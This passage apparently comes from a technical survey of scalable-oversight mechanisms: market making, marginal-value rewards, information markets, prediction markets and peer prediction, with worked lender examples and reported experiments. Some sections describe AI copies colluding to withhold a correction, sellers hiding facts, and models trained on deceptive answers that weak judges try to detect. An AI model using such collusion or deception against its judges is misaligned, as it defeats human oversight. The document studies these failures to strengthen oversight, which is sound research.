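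Even that kind of trader doesn't fix the problem in the example. It would show a head whenever the forecast was below the judge's current estimate and a tail whenever it was above. As with the lender, play is in equilibrium when the forecast equals the current estimate and the trader shows heads or tails with equal probability. The predictor then opens at 500, whether the coins include 530 heads or 900. If there are far more rounds than coins, the opening forecast is close to the true count by the same reasoning, but by the end the judge has looked at every coin.

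### Citing the market's own predictions

Hubinger's stronger reply lets the trader cite the predictor's answers to other questions. The trader could argue that the predictor's forecasts are 262 heads among the first 500 coins and 268 among the rest, which add up to 530. The judge checks only the addition. Hubinger gave his proof for a list of numbers, like the one in the debate about a sum, and it works up from the shortest lists. The judge can check a single item directly. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, the only acceptable argument about a longer list gives the right total, so the trader could exploit any other forecast. A single round is then enough for any number of coins.

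This greatly changes the scheme's theoretical reach. Shah had compared market making without such citations to the class NP, because everything that convinces the judge must fit in the transcript. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) lists debate at PSPACE and market making at EXP, the questions a program can answer in time that grows exponentially with their length. If arguments can also include pointers to texts too long for the judge to read, market making reaches R, the yes-or-no questions that some program always answers eventually. These results assume perfectly trained models and a judge who follows the right strategy for each question.

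Shah replied that the judge now has to trust predictions they can't check. Early in training many of those predictions are wrong, and the judge would reward arguments that rely on them. Two wrong predictions can also support each other. The trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that prediction by citing the first. (HCH can be circular in the same way.) Hubinger agreed that the judge has to insist on smaller and smaller questions, and thought this was possible in principle for anything a program can compute, but Shah doubted that people could do it in practice.

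Someone else in the discussion suggested that correct answers would spread from small cases to larger ones, because a judge who understands the system would trust the predictor more on simpler questions. That seems reasonable for coins, but it is less clear what the simpler cases would be for a question like whether the hospital should sign its contract.

Small errors also build up, as in amplification. Counting 1,000 coins by repeatedly halving the pile involves 1,999 predictions, including the final one. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and errors never cancelled, the final count would be right about 14% of the time.

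### Prompted versions

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a toy version with open-weight language models in the two roles, but did not implement the reinforcement learning that is supposed to produce the equilibrium.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 models, also without training them for the roles. In each run, the same model acted as both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader, told not to make anything up, then wrote one sentence to raise or lower that probability as much as possible. The market maker could give up to ten judgments, and the run ended early if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points.

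| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, but individual results differed widely from the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 3 on Scruples. Almost all of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came from its 70B model, which gained 17 points while the other three Llama models averaged 1. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

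These results provide little evidence about whether market making reaches a judge's informed opinion, because the market maker was revising its own answer instead of forecasting a separate judge's. The gains may also come from giving the model several attempts, since the reported baseline is only its first judgment. A fairer test would compare them with the gains from asking the same model to reconsider just as often without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since a run that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.65 counts as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes and is still moving.

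### Paying for the effect on the decision

Market making rewards the trader for changing an opinion, whether or not the change is an improvement. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *marginal-value mechanism*, which rewards improvements to a decision. The improvements are valued only at the end. Copies of one AI system, all with the same information $K$, take turns giving the judge a message or saying nothing. After each message, the judge records the decision they would now make. The process ends when a copy expects that anything it could add would earn less than silence.

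Let $m_n$ be the $n$th message, $p(m_n)$ its price (for instance the effort of reading it), $d_n$ the judge's decision after that message, and $N$ the number of messages. The copy that gave the $n$th message earns

$$R_n = E\big[\,U(d_n) - U(d_{n-1}) \;\big|\; m_1,\dots,m_N\,\big] - p(m_n).$$

The judge therefore assesses how much better or worse each message made the decision, given everything disclosed by the end. A message that seemed helpful at first can receive a negative reward.

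The lender decides which probability to report, and the utility is the logarithmic score, measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The table shows the gain from each disclosure if it is free.

| Disclosure | Valued on the evidence up to that point | Valued when the lender knows both facts |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment alone | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The seasonal trade, after the missed payment | 0.092 | 0.092 |
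| Both facts at once | 0.044 | 0.044 |

An adviser paid immediately would mention only the missed payment and earn 0.311. Under the marginal-value mechanism, another copy of the adviser then gains 0.092 by adding the correction, leaving the first copy with −0.047. If the first copy mentioned only the seasonal trade, it would end up with −0.019. It does best by disclosing both facts at once.

The paper prints larger gains for immediate payment, $\log 0.4 - \log 0.1 \approx 1.386$ and $\log 0.2 - \log 0.1 \approx 0.693$, but these apply only if the firm defaults. If it doesn't, the same changes of forecast lose 0.405 and 0.118. The paper's formula for the value of information averages over both outcomes, with default probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and gives 0.311 and 0.044. The incentive to stop at the missed payment is the same with either pair of gains.

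The mechanism works only if another copy can always speak and each copy cares about its own reward. A fixed number of copies could agree to mention only the missed payment and share 0.311, because one copy's gain isn't another's loss. A further copy would break that agreement by earning 0.092 for the correction.

### Testing the equilibrium theorem

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the idea of an *inextensible* message to describe a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, where every copy does the best it can in every situation that might arise. A reply "extends" what came before if it improves the decision by at least its price, judged on everything disclosed up to and including the reply. A message is inextensible if every reply that extends it can itself be extended by a further message that makes the whole sequence inextensible. Their theorem is that, in equilibrium, the opening message is inextensible,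 all later copies stay silent, and no other inextensible message has a higher value judged on its own contents.

As written, the words "at least" let silence count as a reply, because it improves the decision by 0 at a price of 0. Every sequence then has a further reply, so the definition has no base case. Requiring the improvement to exceed the price fixes this.

The proof also includes the claim that if the opening message weren't inextensible, the next copy could profitably deviate by replying, which would contradict equilibrium. But replying may already be part of that copy's equilibrium strategy, in which case it isn't a deviation and there is no contradiction. The proof needs to show that the opening copy would prefer to send a different message.

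We can repair it by letting the opening copy put all the later disclosures into its own message. When the copies' rewards are added together, the values of the intermediate decisions cancel, leaving the improvement from the judge's original decision to the last one, minus all the prices. A copy that combines the messages earns this whole sum. Later copies never accept a negative reward, since staying silent earns 0, so the combined message earns at least as much as the original opening, and more if any later copy would have gained. In the lender's case, the combined message earns 0.044 instead of −0.047.

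With both changes, the theorem holds under a few further conditions. $K$ must contain finitely many facts, messages must be allowed to be as long as necessary, and prices must add up. Copies must also stay silent when a reply would earn exactly zero, and their replies must depend only on what the judge knows, not on how earlier copies divided that information into messages.

If disclosure is free, the repaired theorem implies that the only openings that survive are those that already lead the judge to a decision as good as the full-information decision $x_K$. If the judge's decision were worse, some copy would gain by revealing the rest of $K$, and nobody could answer that. For a forecast with a logarithmic score, this decision is to report $P(Y \mid K)$ itself.

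### When a true claim costs too much to defend

This result can fail when disclosing evidence has a cost, as in the earlier example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, where a cheap refutation deters anyone from making a true claim because defending the claim costs 100. The judge starts with option 0, and option 1 is better on the full evidence. Suppose that, on the evidence disclosed so far, the better option is always worth 1 and the other 0, and that the claim and its refutation cost 0.01 each. If different copies disclose the three facts in turn, their rewards are as follows.

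| The judge has heard | Choice | Copy making the claim | Copy refuting it | Copy defending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the claim | 1 | 0.99 | | |
| the claim and the refutation | 0 | −1.01 | 0.99 | |
| all three facts | 1 | 0.99 | −1.01 | −99 |

No copy will make the defence, so the copy with the claim expects −1.01 if it speaks, and it stays silent. Adding the defence to the opening message doesn't help, because that message would earn −99.02. Given everything the system knows, the best thing to tell the judge is the claim alone, which is worth 0.99.

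If the defence cost 0.5, a copy would earn 0.5 by making it. The refutation would then lose money, so nobody would offer it, and the claim could stand without the judge hearing the defence. Higher stakes have the same effect. If the right choice were worth 200, paying 100 to defend it would be worthwhile. The mechanism works best when a good defence costs less than the decision is worth. This may not be true of minor decisions that depend on long technical arguments.

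### Buying information after reading it

The marginal-value mechanism is meant for training AI systems, which have to generate their messages. For information that sellers already hold, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start from the Information Bazaar, a simulated market that Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. The market addresses the *buyer's inspection paradox*, in which a buyer has to see information to know its worth but then no longer needs to pay for it. A language model shops for the buyer. It reads each passage on offer, decides whether to buy it, and forgets whatever it rejects.

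Rahaman and colleagues filled the market with passages from 725 research papers. Each of their questions had a "gold" passage known to answer it. In one experiment, models saw the gold passage and two alternatives, either in full or by title only, before deciding what to buy. Seeing the full text made GPT-4 buy only the gold passage about 17 percentage points more often. The increase was about 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In another experiment, GPT-4 compared answers from Llama 2 shoppers and tended to prefer those from shoppers who could read passages before buying them, especially when the shoppers spent more. Answers from shoppers who couldn't read first stopped improving once they had spent about \$50.

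But a shopping agent that reads only about the missed payment would value it at 0.311 and buy it, leaving the lender at 0.4. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol addresses this by letting the agent buy further information to judge each offer.

Under a simpler protocol that they reject, information bought to judge an offer isn't available for the final decision. Their example is a choice between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, another that rice is unhealthy, and at the next level a third offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who can't use that last fact in the final decision does best to eat rice. Recursive inspection lets the buyer keep everything bought at deeper levels, and so choose the boiled legumes.

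The protocol's optimality theorem concerns the average result, before the buyer learns the sellers' information. Suppose that, in the earlier lender example, each fact is priced at 0.03 and the market offers the fact about seasonal trade only as help in judging the missed payment. The agent works from the deepest level upwards.

| What the lender buys | Forecast | Expected score after prices |
|---|---|---|
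| nothing | 0.1 | −0.545 |
| the missed payment, after reading only that | 0.4 | −0.622 |
| both facts, under recursive inspection | 0.2 | −0.560 |

Recursive inspection does better than reading one item, but in this case buying nothing would have been better still. At the deepest level, the agent sees both facts but can decide only whether to buy the news of seasonal trade. If it doesn't, it will forget that news, buy the news of the missed payment and mislead the lender, so it pays 0.03 to prevent a loss of 0.092. Buying the news of the missed payment pays off on average across firms that missed a payment, because two thirds of them don't have seasonal trade. For those firms, buying nothing scores −1.204, while buying that news scores −0.744 even if the lender only moves to 0.4.

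The theorem also requires the buyer to learn from what the agent leaves unbought. At these prices, the agent buys the second fact when trade is seasonal and leaves it when it isn't. A lender who sees only the missed payment can therefore infer that trade isn't seasonal, and should say 0.5. The paper's formulas appear to condition only on the contents of what the agent bought, which gives 0.4. A buyer who ignored what was left unbought would do worse on average than one who made the same purchases and took it into account, so the theorem would fail.

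Even with that correction, the theorem takes the sellers' offers as given and compares ways of choosing among them. If the only seller who knows about the seasonal trade wants the lender to refuse the loan, that seller may never offer the fact. The agent then buys only the fact about the missed payment, and the lender has no reason to think anything is missing.

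## Working out when separate systems pool what they know

A seller in an information market may hold back a relevant fact, but evidence can also go unused when everyone is honest. Suppose two AI systems each see one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits differ. Whatever a system sees, the other bit is as likely to match it as not, so both systems report 0.5. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other. Anyone who saw both bits would know the answer, so the full-information posterior is 0 or 1. (With several systems, $K$ is all their evidence combined.)

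### Why honest forecasters end up agreeing

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior must assign a claim the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. This means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If the numbers differed, each would treat the other's number as evidence and revise their own.

Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of messages two people need to reach approximate agreement depends on how closely they want to agree, but not on how much evidence they hold. In his simplest protocol, they take turns stating their current probabilities. In a coarser one, they report only whether their probability is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an outsider who has heard only the messages so far.

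Sometimes this exchange pools all the advisers' information. Suppose one adviser knows only that a firm has missed a payment, another knows only that its trade is seasonal, and both know the default rates in the lender's table. The first adviser says 0.4. The second infers that the firm has missed a payment, since the first would otherwise have said 0.08, and replies 0.2. The first then infers that the trade is seasonal. Both now hold the full-information posterior of 0.2, although they have told each other only their probabilities.

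The failure with two bits occurs partly because the bits are exactly fair. If the first bit were 1 with probability 0.51, the system holding the second bit would report 0.51 or 0.49, depending on its bit, and the other system could work out the answer. But this requires exact reports. In the coarser protocol, with a threshold above 0.01, both systems would report "medium" and stay near 0.5.

### When agreement is enough

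Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, show that forecasters who agree must also be close to the full-information posterior if their signals are *substitutes*. They measure the value of a signal by how much it lowers the expected squared error of a forecast. Two signals are substitutes if neither is more valuable to someone who already has the other.

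Their condition, *rectangle substitutes*, requires this to remain true whatever partial information has come out. Let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ be the two systems' signals, and let $S$ and $T$ be sets of signals that the messages might leave possible for each. Write $\mu$ for the expected value of $Y$ given whatever appears in its subscript. For every $S$ and $T$,

$$E[(Y-\mu_{S\tau})^2 - (Y-\mu_{\sigma\tau})^2 \mid S,T] \;\le\; E[(Y-\mu_{ST})^2 - (Y-\mu_{\sigma T})^2 \mid S,T].$$

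The left side is the value of $\sigma$ to someone who knows $\tau$, and the right side is its value to an outsider who knows only $S$ and $T$. In the two-bit case, the left side is 1/4 because the second bit turns even odds into certainty, and the right side is 0 because one bit alone is useless.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two systems' probabilities when their exchange ends. If the condition holds and $\tfrac14 E[(a-b)^2] \le \epsilon$, then the expected squared distance of each probability from $P(Y \mid K)$ is at most $10\,\epsilon^{1/3}$.

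The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the systems nearly agree, their probabilities usually fall in the same interval, so the second system would learn little from being told which interval contains the first system's probability. If an outsider knows that interval, the rest of the first system's evidence can move the outsider's estimate only within it. By the substitutes condition, the rest of that evidence is worth no more to the second system than to the outsider, so the second system has little left to learn from the first.

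The bound is loose. It guarantees an expected squared distance of 0.01, which is a typical error of 0.1, only when the typical disagreement is about 0.00006 or less. But Frongillo and colleagues also show that, under the same condition, a single exchange in which each system announces its initial probability, rounded to the nearest 0.01, brings the expected squared distance to at most 0.0001.

Systems can fail to pool what they know even if their signals are substitutes at the outset. In another example from the paper, both systems see a coin toss, and each also sees a bit. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. Asked for the probability that the bits differ, both systems say 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so they always agree and never find the answer. To an outsider, the first system's signal is worth 0.16, mostly because it includes the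 coin toss, and the second system's signal then adds only 0.09. But once everyone knows the toss, either bit alone is worth nothing, while the two together are worth 0.09.

The lender's two facts also violate the condition. Knowing whether trade is seasonal lowers the expected squared error by 0.0002 on its own, but by 0.00125 for someone who knows whether the firm missed a payment. The two advisers still pooled their evidence, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An approximate version of the theorem adds the size of the worst violation, here about 0.001, to the bound. That figure is an average over all firms, and the error could be much larger for the few that have missed a payment.

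Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove a similar result for any number of forecasters whose signals are independent given the outcome. For example, tests of a software patch meet this condition if, once we know whether the patch works, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. If each of $n$ forecasters has private evidence that could improve the shared forecast's expected logarithmic score by at most $\epsilon$, pooling all of it could improve the score by at most $n\epsilon$. With five forecasters and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shared forecast's expected score is at most 0.005 below the pooled forecast's.

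### Traders who can wait

These theorems assume honest reports, whereas a *prediction market* pays traders for them. Each trader moves a price, which serves as the market's probability, and once the outcome is known, earns the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. But a trader may earn more by waiting. If the two systems revealed their bits in such a market, the first would earn nothing and the second would earn $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so each would want to go second. When signals are independent given the outcome, however, traders do best to reveal them as early as possible. Chen and Waggoner, in *Informational Substitutes* (2017), show that it is an equilibrium for traders to reveal everything immediately roughly when signals are substitutes in a strong sense.

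In 2012, Michael Ostrovsky proved that prices converge to the pooled value, even if traders delay or bluff, when the *security* (the asset whose payment depends on the answer) is *separable*. The result holds in every equilibrium, whatever the prior and the starting price. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) defines a security $X$ as *non-separable* if, for some prior and some price $v$, every trader expects $X$ to be worth exactly $v$ in every possible situation, although its value differs between situations. All other securities are separable. With a separable security, whenever the price has not reached the pooled value, some trader has information that makes trading profitable.

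A security on whether the two bits differ is non-separable, because the price can stay at 0.5. A security on the firm's default is separable, even though the lender's facts aren't substitutes. A trader who knows the payment history expects 0.08 if the firm has paid on time and at least 0.2 if it hasn't, so a fixed price can't match both expectations. Among firms that have missed a payment, the trader who knows about seasonal trade expects either 0.5 or 0.2, so the price can't stay fixed for them either.

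If a security isn't separable, the systems fail to pool their evidence under some priors and equilibria. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) shows that a set of securities can be separable even when its members aren't. For the two bits, a second market on whether the first bit is 1 would be enough. The system that knows this bit would move the price to 0 or 1, and the other system could then answer the original question.

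### Testing Ostrovsky's result with AI traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models pool evidence as the theorem predicts. Three models traded in turn, each with private information about three yes-or-no signals that together determined the answer. The security was separable in all four versions of the task. In the first three versions, each trader saw one signal. In the fourth and hardest, each saw the other two traders' signals but not its own.

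| Version | The security pays if | True signals | Prices with perfect reasoning | Median probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

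In the hardest version, traders have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader would have set the price to 0 if the second and third signals were both no, so a price of 0.5 shows that at least one of them is yes. If the third signal were no, the second trader could infer that the second signal was yes and would know the answer. The second trader also leaves the price at 0.5, so the third signal must be yes. The third trader, who can see that the other two signals are yes, now knows all three and should move the price to 0.

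These results come from 1,772 markets with eight models in January 2026. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they tended to end near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. More rounds and public comments didn't significantly help in the January markets. The models also tended to hold back in public, where their comments were much shorter than their private reasoning.

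These failures don't contradict the theorem, which assumes perfect reasoning. They show that a separable security isn't enough to pool information when traders can't work out what a price implies about other traders' knowledge. People have trouble with this too. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

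### Questions nobody will settle

A prediction market needs an outcome to pay on, and many oversight questions never get one. Paying people to match each other's answers doesn't solve this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo but does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

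Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead score forecasters against a later forecaster who has seen more. Forecasters report one at a time, and each can see all earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with probability $\alpha$. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee. If forecaster $t$ reported $q_t$, the previous report was $q_{t-1}$ and the final one was $r$, each earlier forecaster receives

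$$r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

This is the usual market payment with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Someone who knows about the missed payment and moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 loses 0.047 if the final forecast is 0.2 and gains 0.490 if it is 0.5. The final forecast is 0.5 for the two thirds of firms with a missed payment that don't have seasonal trade, and 0.2 for the rest, so the honest report of 0.4 earns 0.311 on average.

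The final forecaster sees the report and may believe it. This is a problem because payments tend to be higher when the final forecast is close to 0 or 1, so a forecaster may gain by pushing it towards an extreme. The $k$ later forecasters add enough new evidence to outweigh that influence.

For this to work, forecasters must be rational and risk-neutral and share a prior. Their signals must be independent given the outcome, and different signals must lead to different probabilities. The signals must also be neither almost useless nor almost conclusive. Let $\eta$ be the smallest probability of any signal under either outcome, and let $1-\delta$ measure how similar the signals are under the two outcomes, with 1 meaning identical. A forecaster's own probability then differs from the final forecast they expect by at most

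$$\tfrac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k.$$

If each forecaster has one test that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters bring this below 0.01. If the tests are right 60% of the time, it takes 149. Honest reporting can be the best strategy with far fewer. When a test has only two possible results, the only believable lie is to claim the opposite result, and a second formula in the paper gives $k = 6$ for both the 80% and the 60% tests.

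If everyone is honest, each forecaster can work out all the earlier signals from the reports, so the final forecast is exactly the posterior given everything the participants knew. The remaining distance from $P(Y \mid K)$ comes from forecasters who never had a turn. Suppose $k = 6$ and the designer wants about 20 scored forecasters, and so sets $\alpha$ to 1/26. The market then has a 21% chance of closing within six reports. With a prior of 0.5 and tests that are right 80% of the time, the final forecast is 0.8 or 0.2 if the market closes after the first report, although the tests of 26 forecasters would almost certainly have settled the question.

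Besides honesty, there are equilibria in which all the forecasters repeat the same number, which earns them nothing, or all swap "yes" and "no". A designer with $k$ trusted forecasters can put them last, which gives everyone before them a reason to be honest. Without trusted forecasters at the end, the final forecaster determines other people's payments but receives a flat fee, and so has no financial reason to work hard. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the case where forecasting takes effort as an open problem.

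Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of scoring. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 participants in which one group was told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records. This group was significantly more accurate than one with no reward for accuracy. But after reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann calls the evidence sparse and weak, mainly because participants struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay.

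*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a different way to settle such questions. Traders also submit evidence, and an AI judge uses it to resolve the market. The result then depends on how well the judge weighs that evidence.

### Scoring AI systems against each other

*Peer prediction* scores separate answers without combining them into one forecast. Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle that asks how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the right answer is 4. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. Predicting other people's answers correctly is therefore a sign of knowing more.

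Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turn this into a reward for language models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, $A_t$, before and after reading another's, $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If reading one model's answer raises the expert's probability for the other model's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the first answer scores 0.92. The total is the sum of these scores over all pairs of models and all experts, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

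In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction, with an expert of only 135 million parameters, to score answers, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In other tests, ordinary judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the honesty of the answer matters more to a weak expert because it can't work out the answer alone.

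The method is less reliable on individual questions. When one copy of a model answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive.

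Peer prediction also gives no reward for evidence that only one system has, if that evidence doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. If the two systems in the opening example reported their bits, neither report would help an expert predict the other, so both would earn nothing, even though the two reports together settle the question. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no system can be sure it alone has a piece of evidence, but they describe this as a heuristic.

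*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models according to how their answers are statistically related over many questions. Suppose two honest models both say "yes" on 40% of questions, both say "no" on 40%, and disagree on the other 20%, half in each direction. The determinant of this table of frequencies is $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, and the expected reward grows with its square. If one model always says "yes", the determinant falls to 0. If one model instead swaps every "yes" and "no", the determinant becomes −0.15 and the reward is unchanged, so the method identifies honest answers only up to a relabelling.

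### Whose prior the pool uses

The basic theorem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* shows that if all the models and experts share a prior, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. A second theorem lets priors differ, provided they come from the same population and aren't too far apart. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts. For a question with four possible answers, suppose that priors differ by a factor of at most $e$ (about 2.7) and that one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. By the paper's formula, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. The training experiment used four models and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from this theorem.

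Even if the systems share a prior, the judge may have a different one. Suppose the systems start at 0.1 and correctly pool their evidence to reach 0.2, while the judge's prior is 0.3. The evidence has multiplied the systems' odds by 2.25, and applying the same factor to the judge's odds gives a posterior of about 0.49. This correction works if the judge and the systems disagree only about the starting probability. If they also disagree about what the evidence means, the pooled forecast doesn't contain enough information to recover the judge's full-information posterior.

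## Measuring the gap

Theory predicts what ideal participants should conclude. To measure how close an actual judge comes to the full-information posterior, a developer has to run the protocol on questions where that posterior, or a close approximation, is available.

### The procedure

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of the basic comparison. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't settle the question. A judge model that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The same model rejected the answer once it could read the passages, because one of them gave a range of \$100 to \$300 per square foot. Access to the passages was the only difference, so it accounts for the change in verdict.

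To measure what a protocol adds, a developer places it between these two conditions:

1. Choose questions that the judge can't answer reliably alone, but for which someone can supply a full-information verdict.
2. Fix the judge, the evidence set $K$ and the measure of distance before running anything.
3. Ask the judge for a probability with no help.
4. Run the protocol and ask again.
5. Give a judge of the same kind everything in $K$ and ask for a third probability.
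6. Compare the three probabilities, question by question.

A model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, so its earlier answers don't influence later ones. People remember what they have seen and said, so a researcher needs either separate groups or a fixed order with the full evidence last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* questions the same person before and after a debate, and each participant judges only one debate. Counting changes of mind in each direction shows more than accuracy does. Suppose 50 of 100 judges start out right, and a debate corrects 20 of those who were wrong but misleads 15 of those who were right. Accuracy rises by only 5 points, although 35 people have changed their minds. In some runs, the final question is about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether the debate corrected a wider belief.

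A drawback of this design is that people who have just committed to an answer may stick to it. The study also records confidence on a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 rather than as a probability. Someone with no idea which of two statements is true could report 0 on this scale, but should give each statement a probability of 0.5. To compute a distance from the posterior, researchers need to ask for probabilities directly.

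"No help" can also mean several things. The judge may see only the question, the question and the proposed answer, or both of these and an argument from one AI system. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy in which the researcher assigns the consultant's side at random, so half the time the judge hears only the case for a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues note earlier findings that judges agree more with stronger consultants, which lowers accuracy in this set-up. Debate's lead over this baseline can therefore grow as models improve, even if verdicts after debate get no more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead uses open consultancy, where the AI system argues for the answer it reached itself.

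Hidden documents cause a similar problem. If debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see, the judge may gain from the quotations alone. A developer can check this by adding a condition in which the judge sees the same quotations without the arguments.

### What can stand in for the fully informed judge

The closest stand-in for the full-information posterior is the same judge with the whole document, because the prior and the level of skill stay the same. But the judge may read the document badly. When Kumar and colleagues buried the relevant source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of real errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A protocol that points the judge to the right page can therefore outperform the reference. Shortening the document helps. In the same experiments, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors.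 But someone has to choose that 11%, and a poor choice biases the reference.

An expert reads the evidence better than the judge but may have a different prior. In the earlier example, the same evidence moves a prior of 0.1 to 0.2 and a prior of 0.3 to 0.49. If the expert starts at 0.1 and the judge at 0.3, a protocol that brings the judge to exactly 0.49, the correct posterior for the judge's prior, would seem off by 0.29 when measured against the expert.

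Ajeya Cotra proposed a research design called *sandwiching* in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops it. Researchers choose a task at which the AI system is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the system without expert help, and experts assess the result only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who can't fully specify what they want. An expert who took no part in the work judges how well the final document matches the user's intent.

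In a synthetic problem like the lender's, anyone can compute the posterior exactly. This removes doubt about the reference value, but such problems involve few facts, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Real judges also make arithmetic mistakes, so part of a judge's distance from the computed posterior would remain even if the judge had seen every fact.

An answer key can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that, on news summaries, showing judges a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Judges who saw the reference without the article did no better than judges who saw neither. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

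### The share of the accuracy gap closed

Suppose a judge answers 54% of questions correctly with no help, 76% after a debate and 92% with the whole document. The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{76-54}{92-54} = \frac{22}{38} \approx 58\%.$$

With 100 questions, the standard error of the 76% is about 4 points. If the true figure were 72%, the share would be 47%, and if it were 80%, the share would be 68%.

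Bowman and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation. In their protocol, participants chatted with an AI assistant. The tasks were MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about a long story that participants could consult for only five minutes. Five people worked on each task, and the results cover four of the five.

| Task and scoring | Alone | With the assistant | Reference | Share closed |
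|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average person | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 55% |
| MMLU, weighted vote | 66.0% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 50% |
| QuALITY, average person | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% |
| QuALITY, weighted vote | 50.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 83% |

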